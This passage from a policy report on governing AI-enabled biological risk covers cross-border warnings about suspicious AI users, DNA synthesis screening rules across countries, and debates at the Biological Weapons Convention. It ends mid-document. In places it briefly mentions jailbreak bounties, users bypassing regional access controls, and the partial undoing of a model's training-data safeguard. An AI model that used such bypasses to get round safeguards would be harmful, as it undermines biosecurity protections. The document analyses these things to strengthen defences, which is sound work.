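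The company could not have learned either fact from its own records, so an exchange between governments can clear innocent people as well as identify guilty ones. At 69%, the two offices should bring in the police and agree on timing, because an arrest in one country could warn the users in the other. At 0.6%, they should close the case and ask the company to restore the accounts.

### If nobody answers

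Now suppose B has no contact point. A's office contacts B's embassy, which writes to the foreign ministry, which asks the police, who pass the message to the health ministry. If each of those four handovers takes a day and has a 90% chance of going to the right person, the warning takes four days to arrive, if it arrives at all. There is a 34% chance that it doesn't (1 − 0.9⁴). Meanwhile, the users may have noticed the blocked answers and moved to an open model.

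A's office can reduce the delay by agreeing on fallback contacts in advance, such as B's health focal point and a named official at the embassy. It should also warn A's own DNA suppliers and laboratories in general terms, which it can do without waiting for B.

### If the two countries are rivals

If A and B are rivals, B's officials may take the message as an accusation or an attempt to learn what their laboratories are doing. A's officials may worry that B will learn how closely A's company can monitor its users. Caroline Zier, a national security strategist at OpenAI, advised American negotiators to consider what information they could expect from China in return for their own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her advice makes sense for trade secrets, but waiting for an equal exchange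 could be dangerous when people in both countries are at risk.

The worst case is that the accounts seem to belong to a government laboratory in B, because A would then be asking B's office to investigate its own state. The users' location may also be false. Sisson makes a similar point about cyberattacks in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, saying that the country under attack may struggle to tell an accident from an act its rival ordered. A's message should therefore report what the company saw and ask a question that B can answer without describing a secret programme. If A has good evidence of a state weapons programme, a technical contact point is the wrong place to raise it.

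Rivals also cut communication channels when relations are bad, which is when they need them most. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that US-Chinese military talks on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. Governments could agree to continue technical warnings during such disputes, although nothing would force them to do so. A second route for warnings, through scientists or a neutral country, would help if they broke the agreement.

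### If the warning is false

If the company's estimates are accurate, nine out of ten warnings given a 10% chance of being genuine should turn out to be false. Both offices need to understand this from the start. Officers will stop answering after a few false warnings if they expect every one to be genuine, and will ignore the case that matters if they expect too little. If a channel never carries a false warning, its threshold is probably too high.

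When a warning proves false, A's office should send a correction to everyone who received the original, including the other AI companies, and ask each of them to confirm it. This is easy to neglect once the emergency is over. Without a correction, a scientist whom one government has cleared could lose an account with another company or be stopped at a border years later, without knowing why.

### Privacy and scientists under suspicion

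Leong (2026) reports that scientists were among the users in the biological cases that Anthropic disclosed. The article's headline is *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, but its text leaves open whether the users' purposes were scientific or "nefarious". A reader who saw only the headline would judge these people much more harshly than the evidence supports.

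Passing a person's name to another government can do serious harm. Some governments jail people on slight suspicion, and an official could use a biosecurity warning as a pretext to pursue a critic. A company should therefore give names only to its own government and only under a legal order, except perhaps when an attack seems imminent. Before that government passes a name abroad, it should get a written promise that the recipient will use the name only for this case and delete it by a set date. Such promises are hard to enforce, so with some governments it is safer to send no name and accept a slower investigation.

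Reviewers may also treat scientists from a rival country as more suspicious than others who ask the same questions. A company can check for this by hiding the user's country from a second reviewer and comparing the two judgements. Universities could let scientists register approved projects with AI companies in advance, which would prevent some false warnings. However, an insider could use a registered project to conceal harmful work, and scientists at poor institutions might have no one to vouch for them.

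People under investigation usually can't be told at the time. After the case closes, the company or government should tell those it wrongly suspected, unless doing so would expose someone else, and give them a way to correct the record.

### Exercises

The simplest exercise is an unannounced call at three in the morning. It tests whether anyone answers, whether the duty officer knows what the channel is for and how long a proper reply takes. Even ten calls give only a rough estimate of how reliably an office answers. If it answers nine of them, its true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, so the calls should continue for as long as the channel exists.

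Organisers should also test how well they remove sensitive material. They can write a warning about an invented disease, cut it down for a government office and give the result to officials and biologists. The officials say what they would do with it, and the biologists try to work out the missing details. The organisers have cut too much if the officials can't act on the warning, and too little if the biologists can fill in the gaps.

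A full exercise follows one invented case for several days and involves a developer, two governments and a panel of experts. The organisers might remove a contact point halfway through, or make the warning false without telling the players. They should record when each message arrived, who acted on it and whether the correction reached everyone. Rival governments could take part without revealing anything about real laboratories, and an exercise would give their officers a reason to speak before an emergency. Each exercise needs a list of faults and someone responsible for fixing them, because if the same phone goes unanswered in the next exercise, the governments still don't have a working channel.

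## Spreading good practice from one country to others

A good safeguard can prevent the same kind of case in every country that adopts it, whereas a warning deals with one case at a time. Synthesis screening has spread furthest of the safeguards against AI-enabled biological risk. A few companies tried it, governments and industry wrote guidance on it, and then an international body turned the basics into a technical standard. The United States has made screening a condition of public research funding, and American officials are due to test how well suppliers screen.

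A trial shows that a practice is possible, and published guidance lets others copy it. A technical standard lets a buyer in one country and a seller in another write the same requirements into a contract. Legal duties also bind companies that would rather not take part, and independent checks show which companies carry out the practice well. Most practices for AI models have not gone beyond trials and guidance.

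### How suppliers check an order

When a customer orders DNA, the supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match makes it a "sequence of concern", but the supplier may still make it, because vaccine researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses and harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. According to Gammack, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding.

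Checking who is ordering synthetic DNA is harder than checking the sequence they order. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compared four sets of rules from 2024 and found that they agree on the main points. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, they should also confirm that the customer is a legitimate scientist with a legitimate use for it. When a reseller places the order, someone has to check the person who will use the DNA. Most customers order no sequences of concern, so suppliers need only verify their identity.

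These rules don't specify how much proof is enough. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers often describe their purpose only as "research purposes". At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to judge flagged sequences from several organisms, and came away with more sympathy for the people whose job this is. Screening tools also sort matches into risk levels differently, and nobody has standardised the levels across tools or countries.

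AI also makes the sequence check harder, because comparison with a database works best when a dangerous sequence resembles a known one. Toolmakers updated their software after the Microsoft-led study of AI-redesigned proteins, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites later tests in which the updated tools' performance still varied.

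### From a consortium's rules to an international standard

Synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards, and its members follow a common protocol for checking orders and customers. The protocol spread between countries without a treaty. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese company BGI Bio-Solutions joined the consortium in 2017, and GenScript, another supplier with links to China, is also a member. Gammack calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system".

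In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body whose expert committees agree on technical standards, published ISO 20688-2. Most of it concerns the quality of synthetic genes, such as their purity. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, producers following the standard should also have "biorisk management", which includes checks on sequences and customers. Zakaria and colleagues describe the standard as the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening orders, though no country has to adopt it.

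The ISO standard covers less than national rules do. Carter and colleagues list 27 customer-screening practices. The standard explicitly includes ten, partly covers or implies ten, and omits seven, while the American framework of 2024 explicitly included 23. The omissions include checks on government permits and export controls, perhaps because these differ so much between countries. A limited standard is still useful, since a university can write it into a purchase contract without waiting for its government to pass a law.

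The Geneva non-profit IBBIS has made screening cheaper to adopt. Its Common Mechanism project offers suppliers free, open-source screening software and forms for new customers and for orders of concern. IBBIS also leads a consortium that tries to align screening standards, according to *Closing the implementation gap*. Experts from four continents helped develop the Common Mechanism, and Zakaria and colleagues explain that IBBIS hosts it in Switzerland to avoid appearing to follow any one country's system. IBBIS staff co-wrote both that paper and the one by Carter and colleagues, so these descriptions come partly from inside the organisation.

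### The American policy of November 2026

In June 2026 an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asked Congress to make screening mandatory. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and executives of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. The signatories also want suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening.

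The letter describes the evidence on how much AI currently adds to the danger as "genuinely mixed" and says that the case for screening doesn't depend on any view of AI. This helps explain why people who disagree about AI regulation signed it. The letter was also easy for AI companies to sign, because the work would fall mainly on another industry. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to support it, since a law would make their competitors pay for screening too.

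A 2024 US framework already required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, but they missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, a stricter part of the old framework was due to take effect on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, complained that suppliers would have to start flagging sequences by what they do rather than what they resemble, and that the promised guidance had not appeared.

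The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, with software that the standards institute NIST has verified. They must also confirm who each customer is, report any flagged order and keep their records for at least eight years.

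A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and run mock attacks on screening tools and suppliers. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years afterwards, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the policy will be in full force in October 2027.

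Biosecurity experts gave the policy a cautious welcome. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays *Science*'s interviews with three of them. Drew Endy of Stanford sees real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubts NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the rules to make misuse harder, but regrets that they bind only researchers with federal funding and exempt the shortest sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points to the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these but doesn't require it. She also notes that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering it, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

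NTI mainly objects that the policy leaves out privately funded buyers. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also revise the policy. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law covering every supplier in the American market. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes one of them, S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers. The Congressional Research Service reports that the international consortium has not yet decided how to fit the policy into its protocol.

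### British, European and Chinese rules

Britain's voluntary screening guidance of October 2024 closely follows the earlier American guidance, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The European Commission proposed a more ambitious text, the Biotech Act, in December 2025, arguing that national rules on dangerous synthetic DNA differ or don't exist. The Act isn't yet law, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed it as a proposal in April. Ministers have since agreed a negotiating position on a companion directive, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*, but that directive covers modified microorganisms and organs, not screening.

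Before the November policy, ChinaTalk reported that China had no mandatory national system for screening orders. Some sections of its Biosecurity Law could plausibly support one. Beijing would have an advantage in checking customers, since it already verifies the identity of most of its population for other purposes.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
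| Status | Condition of federal life-science funding, in full force from October 2027 | Voluntary guidance | Proposed regulation | No mandatory national screening |
| Who is covered | Funded researchers and the suppliers they use | All users and suppliers, including resellers | Suppliers and makers of benchtop machines | Companies that choose to screen, such as members of the consortium |
| Customers and records | Verify customers; report flagged orders; keep records for at least eight years | Verify identity for every order; ask customers to update their details every 18 months | Report suspicious transactions | Consortium members follow its protocol |
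| Benchtop machines | Refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised | Guidance applies to manufacturers | Built-in screening | No national screening duty |
| If a supplier or buyer doesn't comply | Loss of funding for the buyer; a supplier needs certification to sell to funded researchers | No penalty under the guidance | Depends on the final law | No national duty to enforce |

The proposed European rules could apply more widely than the American ones because they would bind suppliers regardless of who funds their customers. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, wants to go further and license the people who may receive dangerous products, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs (EESC 2026). Licensing would spare suppliers much of the work of judging which customers are legitimate. But it would also let officials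 stop a scientist's work, and slow licensing decisions could delay a vaccine project for months.

### The gaps between countries

No binding global standard requires suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to use the same checks. As a result, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, how closely an order is checked can depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous it is. Zakaria and colleagues found that suppliers and regulators use different lists of dangerous sequences, different minimum lengths and different rules for when to consult someone senior. The same order can therefore pass in one country and be stopped in another, even if both governments say they require screening. The governments could find such differences by sending the same made-up orders to suppliers in both countries.

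Suppliers also can't see what a customer has bought or failed to buy elsewhere. American screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, but NTI's account of the policy doesn't mention telling foreign governments. So a customer turned down by one supplier can try another abroad. The contact points that INHR recommends could pass on the most serious cases. For routine ones, *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a legal "safe harbor" that would protect companies when they share information with each other. An agreement between countries would have to let customers correct mistakes, for the same reasons that apply to warnings about AI users.

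Screening is least common where governments have no rules on it. Zakaria and colleagues cite a world map of more than 700 suppliers, only 69 of which have screening that outsiders can identify. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers said their suppliers did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of rules and to cost, not to opposition.

The figure of 69 probably understates how many suppliers screen, because a company can check orders without advertising it. It also counts small and large firms equally, although firms with most of the world's capacity already screen. Joshua and colleagues want attackers to remain unsure which suppliers would let an order through, so a public count can't be the main measure of progress. An organisation such as IBBIS could collect the answers in confidence and publish only totals for large regions.

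The American policy doesn't cover benchtop machines that laboratories already own, and their owners can sell them to buyers in other countries. This gap will last for years. Governments could ask manufacturers to tell each other when they learn that a machine has moved, although a manufacturer may not know where its older machines are.

### Practices for AI models

Governments agree much less about AI models than about DNA orders. Most leading developers test their models for dangerous biological capabilities before release, and government institutes have written testing guidance. No broad federal law in the United States requires these tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments make developers of the most capable models test for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a public agency. Such a law would make all of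 these developers test their models, but it would not settle which result should stop a release, because developers' risk thresholds differ.

The next practice is stronger safeguards on general-purpose models, such as filters that block dangerous biological questions. OpenAI has offered outsiders up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats its filters. This is a form of independent check that other developers could copy cheaply. It is weaker than the tests planned for DNA suppliers, because the company being tested writes the rules, judges the entries and decides what the public learns.

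Safeguards also vary between countries. ChinaTalk considers Chinese models about as capable as Western ones on biological tests but much less well protected, though the Shanghai tests found failures in American models too. Blocking whole regions seems to work poorly. The Congressional Research Service notes that some users in Anthropic's September report on misuse had bypassed regional access controls, and that the company described the people in the report as working scientists. If honest scientists evade a block to do their research, the company has more trouble telling them from attackers.

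Managed access for biological AI models works much like customer checks by DNA suppliers. A developer runs the model on its own servers and gives access to people who can show who they are and why they need it. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind-6 in a similar way, and Zakaria and colleagues cite proposals to grade access to biological tools by the tools' capability. The experience of DNA suppliers should transfer, including their failures, since "research purposes" will be as uninformative on an application to use a model as it is on a DNA order.

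Many biological models come from university groups that have nobody to review applications for access. It would be wasteful for each group to run its own review office. A shared service might work better, checking each scientist once and giving the result to many developers to accept. Most of the tools would not need this check, because they predict things like enzyme stability and give an attacker no obvious help.

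A fourth practice is to keep sensitive data out of a model's training. If the data is already public, others can undo this protection, as researchers partly did with Evo 2. Controlling access may work better for new data. The National Academies listed the shortage of data on dangerous viral traits as an obstacle to designing new viruses, and producing such data helps remove that obstacle. Laboratories could store the riskiest measurements with a trusted host and give access to vetted users, as was done for the screening-software study.

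American policy does little of this so far. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government's July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not cover purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. One Senate bill would have NIST help prepare certain biological datasets for use in AI models. Withholding dangerous data is compatible with preparing other data for AI if someone first decides which datasets are dangerous. Making that decision jointly with other countries would stop a laboratory abroad from publishing data that an American one had withheld.

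### The claim that under 3% of models have safeguards

NTI says that fewer than 3% of biological AI models have safeguards. The International AI Safety Report puts the figure at 3% of 375 tools, and both probably rely on the same survey. A share that rounds to 3% means 10 to 13 tools, so "fewer than 3%" would be correct for 10 or 11 and slightly too low for 12 or 13, a difference that hardly matters.

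A more important limitation is that the survey counted all kinds of tool. Suppose only 40 of the 375 could help anyone cause serious harm. The 11 tools with safeguards might all be among those 40, in which case about 28% of the dangerous tools would have protection, or none of them might be. The survey's headline figure fits either case, so it supports the claim that safeguards are rare but doesn't measure how exposed the world is. It also doesn't show whether the safeguards work. For example, the gap in Evo 2's training data would count as a safeguard despite its limits. For a joint assessment, experts should first sort the tools by danger and then count those whose safeguards have survived an attempt to remove them.

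### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release argue that anyone can inspect an open model, reproduce its results and find its faults. A laboratory in a poor country can use it without paying an American company or asking its permission, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data abroad. Open models also help people build defences, including screening software. Most biological models pose little danger, and scientists who have to apply for each one will do less research. If a comparable model is already public, withholding another may not protect anyone.

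The main reply is that an open model can't be taken back once it is released. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter the same day, but people who have downloaded an open model can keep the old version and remove its protections. ChinaTalk raises this concern particularly about China, which is promoting both open models and biotechnology.

The argument that a comparable model is already public also gets weaker each time it is used. Suppose a developer may release any model that gives attackers at most 5% more help than the best one already available. Each release then becomes the baseline for the next. After 15 releases that each add the full 5%, the help available will have slightly more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ = 2.08), although every developer followed the rule. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools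 available in a given year, but would then have to explain to a developer why it may not publish a model barely better than one another developer has already released.

Neither argument applies to every model. Openly releasing a tool that predicts protein stability has large benefits and little danger. Releasing a model that could help to design a more transmissible virus needs much stronger evidence of safety, because nobody can reverse the release. It is sensible to test the few models that carry this kind of risk while they are still closed, and to leave the others alone. Developers could also publish a risky model's methods and test results but withhold its weights, though this would make the results harder for other scientists to check.

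Disagreement about open models need not delay work on DNA synthesis controls. The signatories of the June letter include both the head of policy at EleutherAI, a group known for releasing open models, and the chief executives of companies that keep their best models closed. People who want models to be open have good reason to support controls at the point where a design becomes a physical product.

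### Norms that spread without law

Some practices spread because scientists expect them of each other. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, published in 2021, are ten principles for codes of conduct. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership developed them after China promoted a code of conduct for scientists at the BWC. Their topics include training, research management, publication of results and institutional responsibilities. A university can adapt the guidelines to its own rules without waiting for a government, and neither China nor the United States can as easily dismiss them as foreign, because institutions from both countries helped develop them.

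The guidelines are not enforced through inspections or penalties, and they predate today's chatbots and biological models. A university could easily extend a code on considering misuse before publication to cover model weights and training data. The test of adoption is whether anyone behaves differently, so a project whose plans changed because of the principles is stronger evidence than a university posting them on its website.

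Funders who join the Bio Funders Compact, which NTI promotes, agree to consider biosafety and biosecurity when they decide which life-science research to support. Grant conditions can reach a laboratory in a country that has no law on the subject, and they give applicants an immediate financial reason to comply. A funder could, for example, pay for a model's development only if the applicant had considered how to release it, or insist that DNA come from suppliers that screen. The American policy also attaches conditions to funding, but it has more force because federal money is hard to replace and a false claim has legal consequences. The Compact binds only those who join, so an applicant with a risky project can still look for a less careful funder.

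### Telling a practice that works from one that is common

Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation placed orders that screening should have stopped. Nearly every supplier shipped them, including almost all the consortium members in the test. Membership showed only that a company had promised to screen, so governments that judged their protection by counting members would have been badly misled.

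Joshua and colleagues avoid this mistake by setting separate targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The second target matters as much as the first. Suppose 95% of suppliers in Country A screen their orders, but only 30% of those catch a test order. In Country B, only half the suppliers screen, but 90% of those catch it. Country A would rank far ahead on adoption, but only 28.5% of all its suppliers (0.95 × 0.3) would catch the order, compared with 45% in Country B.

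A test should also record what happens to harmless orders, because a supplier that refused everything would pass a test made up only of dangerous ones. Joshua and colleagues include low cost and easy access for legitimate customers among their goals. Testers could send each supplier a mix of dangerous and legitimate orders without warning and record how many dangerous orders it stopped, how many legitimate customers it turned away, and how long legitimate customers waited. NIST's planned mock attacks could measure how many dangerous orders are stopped in the American market. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab would be a good partner for NIST if the two governments wanted to test the same tools.

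Serious attacks are too rare to judge a practice by the number it prevents, which would be the ideal measure. ChinaTalk cites a British estimate that each £1 spent on screening averts £3.50 in losses. Such an estimate depends on how often attacks would otherwise happen and how many of them screening would stop, and nobody has observed either number. The estimate is a reasonable argument for trying screening, but tests are needed to show that a particular supplier's checks work.

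The AI equivalent of a shipped test order is an outsider's attempt to defeat a safeguard. Managed access needs a similar test, in which testers pose as applicants with good and bad reasons for using a model. Governments need to know how often a safeguard fails and how many honest scientists it blocks, because its adoption elsewhere doesn't show that it works.

### When a country shouldn't copy

A check that works in one country can fail in another because ordinary behaviour differs. One common check is whether a customer's email address belongs to their institution. Carter and colleagues learned from suppliers that legitimate scientists in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses, even when they work at well-established universities.

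Suppose half of all attackers use a personal address. In a country where only 2% of genuine scientists use one, an attacker is 25 times as likely as a scientist to do so (50 ÷ 2), so a personal address deserves a closer look. In a country where 40% of genuine scientists use one, the ratio is only 1.25, so the address barely helps to distinguish attackers from scientists. A supplier there that refused such orders would turn away 40% of genuine scientists and still miss half of the attackers.

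Official documents vary just as much. In an early form, IBBIS asked well-established institutions for formal approval of orders of concern, usually with a biosafety officer's signature. It learned from feedback that some reputable laboratories, including ones with funding from the Institut Pasteur, had no such approval process. IBBIS changed the form so that these institutions can provide the same assurance with other evidence, such as their legal registration or biosafety training.

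Governments also have different powers. The American policy works through research grants, so it would have little effect in a country whose government funds little research. That country might do better to work with the foreign foundations that pay for its laboratories. A country with no DNA suppliers of its own has nobody to certify, and would need to set conditions for DNA importers instead. Copying the duty to report suspicious customers would be dangerous where the police use security laws against critics, unless the reports went first to a court or an independent office.

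Zakaria and colleagues warn that suppliers with small budgets may give up altogether if governments require the most advanced screening from the start. They suggest that a new supplier begin by checking sequences against a recognised database, verifying basic customer details, keeping records and naming someone to handle suspicious orders. It can then add more advanced checks, including those for AI-designed sequences, as it gains experience. They see screening as one of several imperfect layers, alongside export controls, oversight within institutions and disease surveillance, so even a basic check adds some protection.

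However, an attacker may look for the country still on the first step. Richer countries could shorten the time spent on that step by paying for software and training, and their own suppliers could apply full checks to dangerous orders from any country. Before adopting a foreign rule, a government should test it on a few dozen past orders from its own laboratories. If the rule would have stopped many orders that local experts know to be legitimate, officials can ask what it was meant to establish and look for a local document that establishes the same thing.

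## Choosing where governments should meet

Governments need a forum to host a joint assessment, keep the list of contact points up to date and call meetings where they compare their rules. The six plausible options are the BWC, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's scientific panel on AI, the network of government AI institutes, direct talks between the United States and China, and the unofficial dialogues in which experts meet without committing their governments.

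| Host | Members | Legal authority | Expertise | Speed | Secrets | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | 189 states, including China, Russia and the US | Bans biological weapons, but has no inspectors | Treaty law; four support staff and no standing science body | Slow: major decisions every five years, by consensus | Poor: formal meetings are webcast | Treaty in force since 1975; current reforms could fail |
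| WHO | Nearly every state except the US | Health regulations bind members; cannot rule on weapons | Outbreaks and laboratory safety, but not tests of AI models | Fast in an outbreak, slow in negotiations | Fair: handles confidential outbreak reports | High, with less money than before |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None | AI more than biology | Yearly, with shorter briefs | Poor: works mostly from published research | Uncertain: the US voted against it |
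| Institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU, without China | None of its own | Testing AI models | Months | Good among allies | Depends on each government's interest |
| US–China talks | Two | None yet, though each can bind its own companies | Whatever each government brings | Fast when both leaders want a result | Good in principle, limited by mistrust | Low |
| Unofficial dialogues | Invited experts | None | AI and biology together | Weeks or months | Fair for opinions; little access to secret evidence | Depends on funders |

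No host does well on every criterion, partly because a wide membership makes it harder to act quickly and keep secrets. The right host also depends on the job. A warning about a suspicious user needs speed and secrecy, while a joint assessment needs good authors whom many governments trust. A duty to screen DNA orders needs legal force, which only governments can supply.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

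The Biological Weapons Convention is the natural first candidate because it already deals with biological weapons and China, Russia and the United States are all members. It bans these weapons regardless of how they are made, so it needs no amendment to cover AI. It also requires each member to stop anyone on its territory from developing them, so it covers terrorists as well as armies. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must also cover AI-enabled risks.

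The BWC's members take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At their annual meeting in December 2025, they could not agree on a programme of work or even on the rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The meeting was planned for three days but ended on the first. Delegations submitted their speeches in writing instead of delivering them, the newsletter CBW Events reported. Of the 189 members, 119 attended.

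The treaty's permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit, has four people, and one of those posts expires in 2027. The chair's October 2025 draft for the BWC Working Group would make that post permanent and add three more. A team of seven would still be much smaller than the one that wrote the International AI Safety Report, and it would also have to run a cooperation programme, several databases and training courses.

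Members have agreed since 1986 to exchange yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Nobody checks the declarations, and there is no penalty for failing to submit one. A decade ago, fewer than half of the members submitted one, but in recent years somewhat more than half have. A government that doesn't submit one may have something to hide, but often no official had time to fill in the forms. Under the chair's draft, struggling governments could complete the forms in stages, and the unit would train their staff.

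The draft would also open a review of the forms at the 2027 conference, which would be a good time to add a question about AI. Governments could declare, for example, whether their defence laboratories train or use biological AI models. Honest answers would partly address Nathan Paxton's worry that rivals will misread each other's research, though false declarations would be hard to detect.

### The working group's last year

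Members set up the working group at their Ninth Review Conference in 2022. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) notes that allegations that some states were doing weapons research prevented agreement on the usual review of the treaty's articles. The conference still agreed to look for ways to strengthen the treaty. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, said this broke a 21-year deadlock. Negotiations on a verification protocol had collapsed in 2001. The group works on seven subjects, including science, transparency, verification and cooperation, and reports to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

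The BWC Working Group's ninth session took place in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie, covers it day by day. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened by citing recent reports that scientists had used AI to design new viruses, and warned that governments might fall behind in understanding and governing such work.

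Delegations work from a draft that marks formally agreed text in green and text agreed only in informal talks in yellow. CBW Events reported that about half the draft was green at the end of the December 2025 session. By the end of August 2026, green and yellow together covered 93.5%. If the draft was still about 33 pages long, as it was in December, about two pages had not been agreed even informally.

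Those two pages contain most of the hard questions, though. Green text is also provisional, because no government has to stand by any part of the draft if the whole fails. In the formal meeting on the first day, several delegations objected to yellow text from the informal talks. Meyer asked them why they sent people to those talks, and later adjourned early, telling everyone to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

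Iran and Russia had raised the main objections in earlier sessions, and a week before the August session their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. But in August the United States was often the outlier. It questioned "legally-binding" verification and wanted to delete the sentence mentioning the Tianjin guidelines for scientists. It also opposed letting donors other than member states pay into a cooperation fund. That would exclude the European Union, and the Netherlands said that in that case it was unlikely to contribute on its own.

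The American position on verification is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. The administration may want better tools for catching violations by other countries while still refusing inspectors at home. In any case, the working group's draft would only set up another group to discuss inspections and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032.

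The tenth and final session is due in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The members' annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December and should set the dates of the 2027 conference. Bencini was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one the process "risks imploding" and would go back to where it was in 2021.

Some delegates have privately discussed moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol contains no promise of cooperation to argue about, and it would suit advice on investigating an attack. But it would be poorly suited to work on AI, because most of that work concerns what people might do before any weapon exists. Governments that want a joint assessment should plan one that can go ahead whatever happens in December.

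### How the science mechanism would work

The most useful part of the draft for this subject is a standing mechanism to review new science and advise the members. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as a hybrid of a body open to every member and a smaller committee. In the current draft, the open body, called the Review Group, would discuss findings and report to members every year, while the Reporting Committee would do more of the technical work. The committee's experts would serve as individuals rather than speak for their governments, and would declare conflicts of interest. Working groups could study one subject for a set time.

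A study of AI might begin with several members asking whether AI agents have made it easier for trained biologists to alter viruses. A temporary group with virologists, AI testers and a DNA supplier would spend eight months on the evidence, and the committee would turn the group's findings into a short report. The Review Group would discuss the report and send it to all 189 members, any of which could ignore it. It would still be the first regular account of the subject from a body that includes both the United States and China.

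In August, delegations settled several important details, including the schedule for reports. Some had wanted only the five-yearly conference to consider reports, which would have made the mechanism nearly useless for AI. The agreed text provides for yearly reports, with a compilation for each conference. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counts this among the session's gains.

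The largest open question is whether the mechanism itself must decide by consensus. Meyer set the issue aside at the start of the week, but it came up again on the last afternoon. According to the UN's automatic transcript, Russia asked for brackets, which mark disputed text, around a whole paragraph because both of its sentences depended on the principle of consensus. Germany then asked for brackets around the words "by consensus". If consensus let one government veto a choice of subject, China could stop a study of open models and the United States could stop one of closed models.

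The chemical weapons treaty has a board that avoids much of this trouble. Its 25 members serve in a personal capacity on rotating terms. At a UNIDIR event during the August session, speakers with experience of such bodies said recording dissent in the final report is legitimate and often more useful than hiding it.

Delegations also disagree about who the experts should be. On the second day, the United States was the only delegation not to join a consensus on wording about regional and gender balance. Uganda's delegate replied later in the week that his country has many outbreaks, and that he would be shocked if people met to discuss them without Uganda. Panama's delegate said that Latin America, Africa and Europe are vulnerable in different ways. The argument for regional balance is scientific as well as political, because an expert who has worked only in rich laboratories may misjudge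 which obstacles matter elsewhere.

Even if the group succeeds in December, the first useful report on AI is unlikely before 2028. Meyer warned that the group may have to write its decisions so that the 2027 conference can put them into effect immediately. If that conference only starts another process, the mechanism could be delayed until 2032, ten years after members decided to develop it.

### Article X and the fear of losing access

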